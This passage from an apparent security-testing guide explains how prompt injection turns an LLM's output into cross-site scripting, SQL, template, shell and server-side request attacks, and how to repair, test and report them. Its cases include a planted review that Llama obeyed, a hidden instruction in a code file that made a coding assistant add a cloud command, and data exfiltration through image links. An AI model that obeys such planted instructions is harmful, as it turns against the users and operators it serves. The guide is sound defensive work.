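|---|---|---|---|
| The page inserted replies as HTML | Script in the attacker's own chat | Encode or sanitise every reply | The script, whoever opens the conversation |
| No strict content security policy | Nothing without injected markup | Forbid injected scripts | The script, in browsers that enforce the policy |
| Scripts could read the login cookie | Nothing without a script | Mark the cookie HttpOnly | Theft of the token, but not actions the script takes in the victim's session |
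| No ownership check | Access to other users' conversations | Check every request on the server | Delivery to anyone who has no right to open the conversation |

The ownership check might not have protected administrators. Quarkslab mentions administrators who review flagged conversations, and their right to open a conversation would let the script reach them. The HttpOnly setting would not have fully protected them either, because a script running in an administrator's page can send requests as that administrator without reading the cookie. Quarkslab mainly recommended repairing how the page handles model output, which would have stopped the script regardless of the other defences.

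Quarkslab's description of the individual flaws as modest fits the script and the cookie, but not the missing ownership check, which exposed patients' medical conversations by itself. Microsoft's examples of Critical flaws include exposing another customer's sensitive data through missing access controls. By those examples, the token theft would be only Important because the victim has to click a link, even though here it led to control of the platform. Microsoft offers the examples for reference only. An owner who rated each flaw separately would have missed the takeover.

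### Repairs for each sink

OWASP advises developers to treat the model "as any other user" and to validate its responses before passing them to other functions. How to validate them depends on the sink.

**Web pages.** If employees don't need formatting, the simplest repair is to insert summaries as plain text, as the helpdesk's chat panel does. If they do, the page can use the safe Markdown converter and sanitiser described earlier, and separately encode any text placed in an attribute or a script. cirosec's *Penetration Testing LLM-Based Web Applications* (2026), an account by professional testers, recommends reading the converter's source code and configuration. Some converters also produce buttons, forms and custom elements such as citations, which a tester who sends only bold tags would miss.

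**Databases.** A prepared statement is enough if the model supplies only a value, such as a ticket number. If the model writes the whole query, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database role, a list of permitted tables and a check of the query's structure. To check the structure, a parser breaks the query into a tree of its parts, and the application rejects any tree that contains a forbidden operation. This is more reliable than searching for forbidden words, which may block a harmless query because a customer's ticket contains the word "delete", and in some databases can miss a query that changes data by calling a function.

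A read-only role does nothing to keep data private. If the helpdesk let customers search their tickets through model-written queries, it would need a different restriction for each of these requests:

| What the query would do | Read-only role | List of permitted tables | Limit to the customer's own rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the customer's own ticket | Blocks it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Read the table of staff accounts | Allows it | Blocks it | Allows it, if the limit covers only tickets |
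| Read another customer's ticket | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks it |

The limit on which rows can be accessed has to use the logged-in customer's identity, not a customer number that the model supplies. cirosec often finds applications that instead connect to other systems with one shared, overly powerful account, because passing on each user's own permissions is harder to build.

**Template engines.** The developer should write the template and pass the model's reply to it as a value. In Jinja2, a reply containing `{{7*7}}` then appears on the page as those characters instead of as 49. The page still has to encode the reply for HTML, since the reply can contain tags.

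Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a flaw that Snyk Labs found in a server that lets models run Amazon's cloud command-line program. The server's tool accepted a second command after the permitted one. An attacker could hide an instruction in a source code file, and a coding assistant that read the file might then add the extra command to an ordinary request. The repair is to start the permitted program directly, with its arguments as a list, so that no shell interprets the text. The tool also needs to restrict the arguments, and its account should have only the cloud permissions that its tasks require.

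**HTTP clients.** The safest design doesn't let the model choose the address. TicketOracle's model could supply only an event's identifier, and the program could build the address from it. If a tool must accept addresses, the program should convert each one to its standard form and compare it with a list of permitted destinations. It should also reject addresses on its own machine and private network. According to GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a vulnerability database, the workplace chat program Mattermost didn't restrict which domains the model could make it contact, so a logged-in user could use prompt injection to extract data from a server that the victim could reach.

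*Egress rules*, which are firewall rules for outgoing connections, can block requests that the program's check misses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking every destination the application doesn't need. They also recommend that administrative services require a login instead of trusting any request from inside the network. Egress rules on the helpdesk's server wouldn't stop an image canary on the staff page, though, because the employee's browser requests the image.

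### What a content security policy and prompt instructions add

A content security policy limits the damage if markup gets through. Quarkslab blamed the lack of a proper policy for the script running, and a strict one would probably have blocked it. Even with that policy, the browser would have treated the reply as HTML, so an attacker could still have added a misleading link for an administrator to click.

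The policy's list of approved domains can also be too generous. In one of cirosec's assessments, the policy allowed images from a domain that an attacker controlled, so a planted prompt could make the model send customers' email addresses there. cirosec says that testers usually rate a weak policy as a minor flaw, but that prompt injection makes it much more serious. Even a perfect policy protects only the pages it covers, not a database query or a summary that someone exports to another program.

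A developer can also intervene at the model's end of the path, with a system prompt that tells the model never to write HTML, template syntax or destructive SQL and to reply with a fixed refusal word instead. This may make the model produce such text less often. But Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call such rules a guardrail, not a security boundary, because Llama still obeyed the instructions in the planted review.

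A prompt instruction can also hide a flaw without repairing it. If the owner adds "never write HTML" to the helpdesk's prompt, the canary may stop appearing in the ticket test even though the page is still unsafe. The retest of a repair should therefore start with the stub.

### What a useful report contains

A developer who receives the report should be able to find the faulty code without repeating the whole investigation. In this invented example, the tester used a different wording from the one that failed 59 times:

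| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Public ticket form, from an ordinary customer account |
| Raw emission | `hv3<b>kzt</b>8wq5` in the summary, attempt 3 |
| String at the sink | `hv3<b>kzt</b>8wq5` in the staff page's HTML, with its brackets unencoded |
| Observed effect | "kzt" appeared in bold for a test employee who opened the ticket |
| Success rate | 14 of 20 attempts with wording B, each in a new conversation; stub, 1 of 1 |
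| Model and setup | Claude Fable 5, exact version, test dates, system prompt, temperature and filters |
| Authority at risk | Employees can open every customer's tickets |
| Root cause | The page inserts summaries as HTML without encoding or sanitising them |
| Repair | Insert summaries as text; run the attached stub test |

The report should state that the only observed effect was bold type. The tester can add that other markup would probably work too because the code contains no sanitiser, but that is an inference from the code. The report should put the model's raw output and the string that reached the sink in separate rows, even when they are identical. A developer who sees only the string at the sink can't tell whether the model wrote the tag or a later program created it.

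Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report the model's part well, giving each model's name, the month of testing and the number of successes. Quarkslab explains clearly how the application's flaws combined, but it gives no success rate and doesn't name the original model, so readers can't judge how often that model would have written the script.

The success rate can also decide whether a company accepts a report. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* takes reports of AI-specific risks, including text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent. Such an attack qualifies only if it works at least 50 per cent of the time. The threshold spares staff from investigating results they can't reproduce, but it's a poor measure of danger because an attacker can repeat a less reliable attack until it works.

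### Turning the canary into a regression test

A *regression test* is an automatic check that an old fault hasn't returned after a change to the code. The stub and the canary already contain most of what the helpdesk needs for one:

1. The stub returns the reply that caused the fault, with the canary in it.
2. An automated browser opens the staff page as a test employee.
3. The test passes if the page shows the canary with its brackets visible and the browser hasn't created a bold element from it.
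4. The same check runs on the reloaded page, the weekly report and every other place where the summary appears.

The test has to check that the canary is visible as well as that it isn't bold. Otherwise, it would also pass if the page were blank or the stub had stopped working. Running the test once on the unrepaired version, where it should fail, confirms that it can detect the fault.

Other sinks need similar pairs of checks. For the web tool, the stub returns one call to a permitted test address and one to a forbidden address on the tester's host, and only the first request should arrive. For the database, a query for the customer's own tickets should work, and a query for the staff accounts should fail.

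These tests don't involve a model, so one unexpected result is enough to stop a release. Results vary in tests with the real model, so the owner can instead record how often the model emits the canary and compare the rate over time. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, an entry on prompt injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), advises testing again whenever developers adopt a new model or update the current model's weights.

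Providers also withdraw models, as Quarkslab found. If the tester saves the full raw reply from a successful attempt, the stub can return it even years later, so the developer can still check the application without the model.

### Is it a flaw in the model or the application?

The report's root cause usually includes a CWE number, and MITRE's *CWE-1426* seems to fit. It covers products that use a generative model without properly checking its output against their security, content or privacy policy. But in the April 2025 version of the entry, MITRE discourages using it to label real vulnerabilities because people often misinterpret it and its definition may change. MITRE has since released CWE 5.0, which made major changes to 1,179 entries according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), so a tester should check whether MITRE still discourages this use.

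MITRE tells analysts to look for a better-known root cause first. It suggests CWE-116 where a product should have encoded the output, and CWE-94 where output goes directly to a component that runs code. It also notes that many reported prompt injections resemble second-order SQL injection, except that the dangerous input comes from a model. MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, an April 2026 list of weaknesses that affect AI products, supports this approach because 13 of its 17 entries are ordinary software weaknesses. One of them is cross-site scripting (CWE-79), the right label for the flaw in the helpdesk's staff page.

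Others also place most of these flaws in the application. The CVE Board oversees CVE, the system that assigns public numbers to vulnerabilities. In the minutes of one of its meetings, an AI working group said that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the same position in its title.

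Companies that run AI products draw the line in different places:

- Google's AI reward programme excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* had earlier explained that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session and that it is hard to tell when two reports describe the same one.
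- OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour from its policy on CVE numbers, but its safety programme accepts some prompt injections. OpenAI may move a report between its safety and security teams.
- Microsoft accepts prompt injection as a vulnerability and rates it by its effect on other users.

Google's first reason doesn't apply once a path reaches another person's session. A tester should therefore lead with the sink and its effect, because a report titled only "prompt injection" may be placed in an excluded category. The lack of a CVE number also proves little. OpenAI generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers, but Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, which it fixed on its servers.

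There is a reasonable case on the other side. GCVE lists three vulnerabilities under CWE-1426 despite MITRE's advice, including one that let an attacker bypass a security feature in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. Some attacks also have no faulty interpreter to repair. If an assistant has permission to send email and instructions in a planted document cause it to send a private file to a stranger, the email program has worked correctly and the message needs no encoding. The failure is that the model followed an instruction from someone with no right to give one, and an application developer can't fully prevent that.

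Even then, the developer chose what the assistant could do without asking the user. The application could require approval before sending a file outside the company, which would limit the harm whichever model it used. MITRE's entry for unnecessary privileges (CWE-250) or missing authorization (CWE-862) may describe such a case better than CWE-1426.

In most cases, replacing the model with a stub that returns the same string shows whether the application is at fault. If a harmful result follows, the application has a flaw that its owner can repair, whoever made the model. The model's provider may also want to know that its model follows planted instructions, but the owner shouldn't wait for a better model before repairing the flaw.
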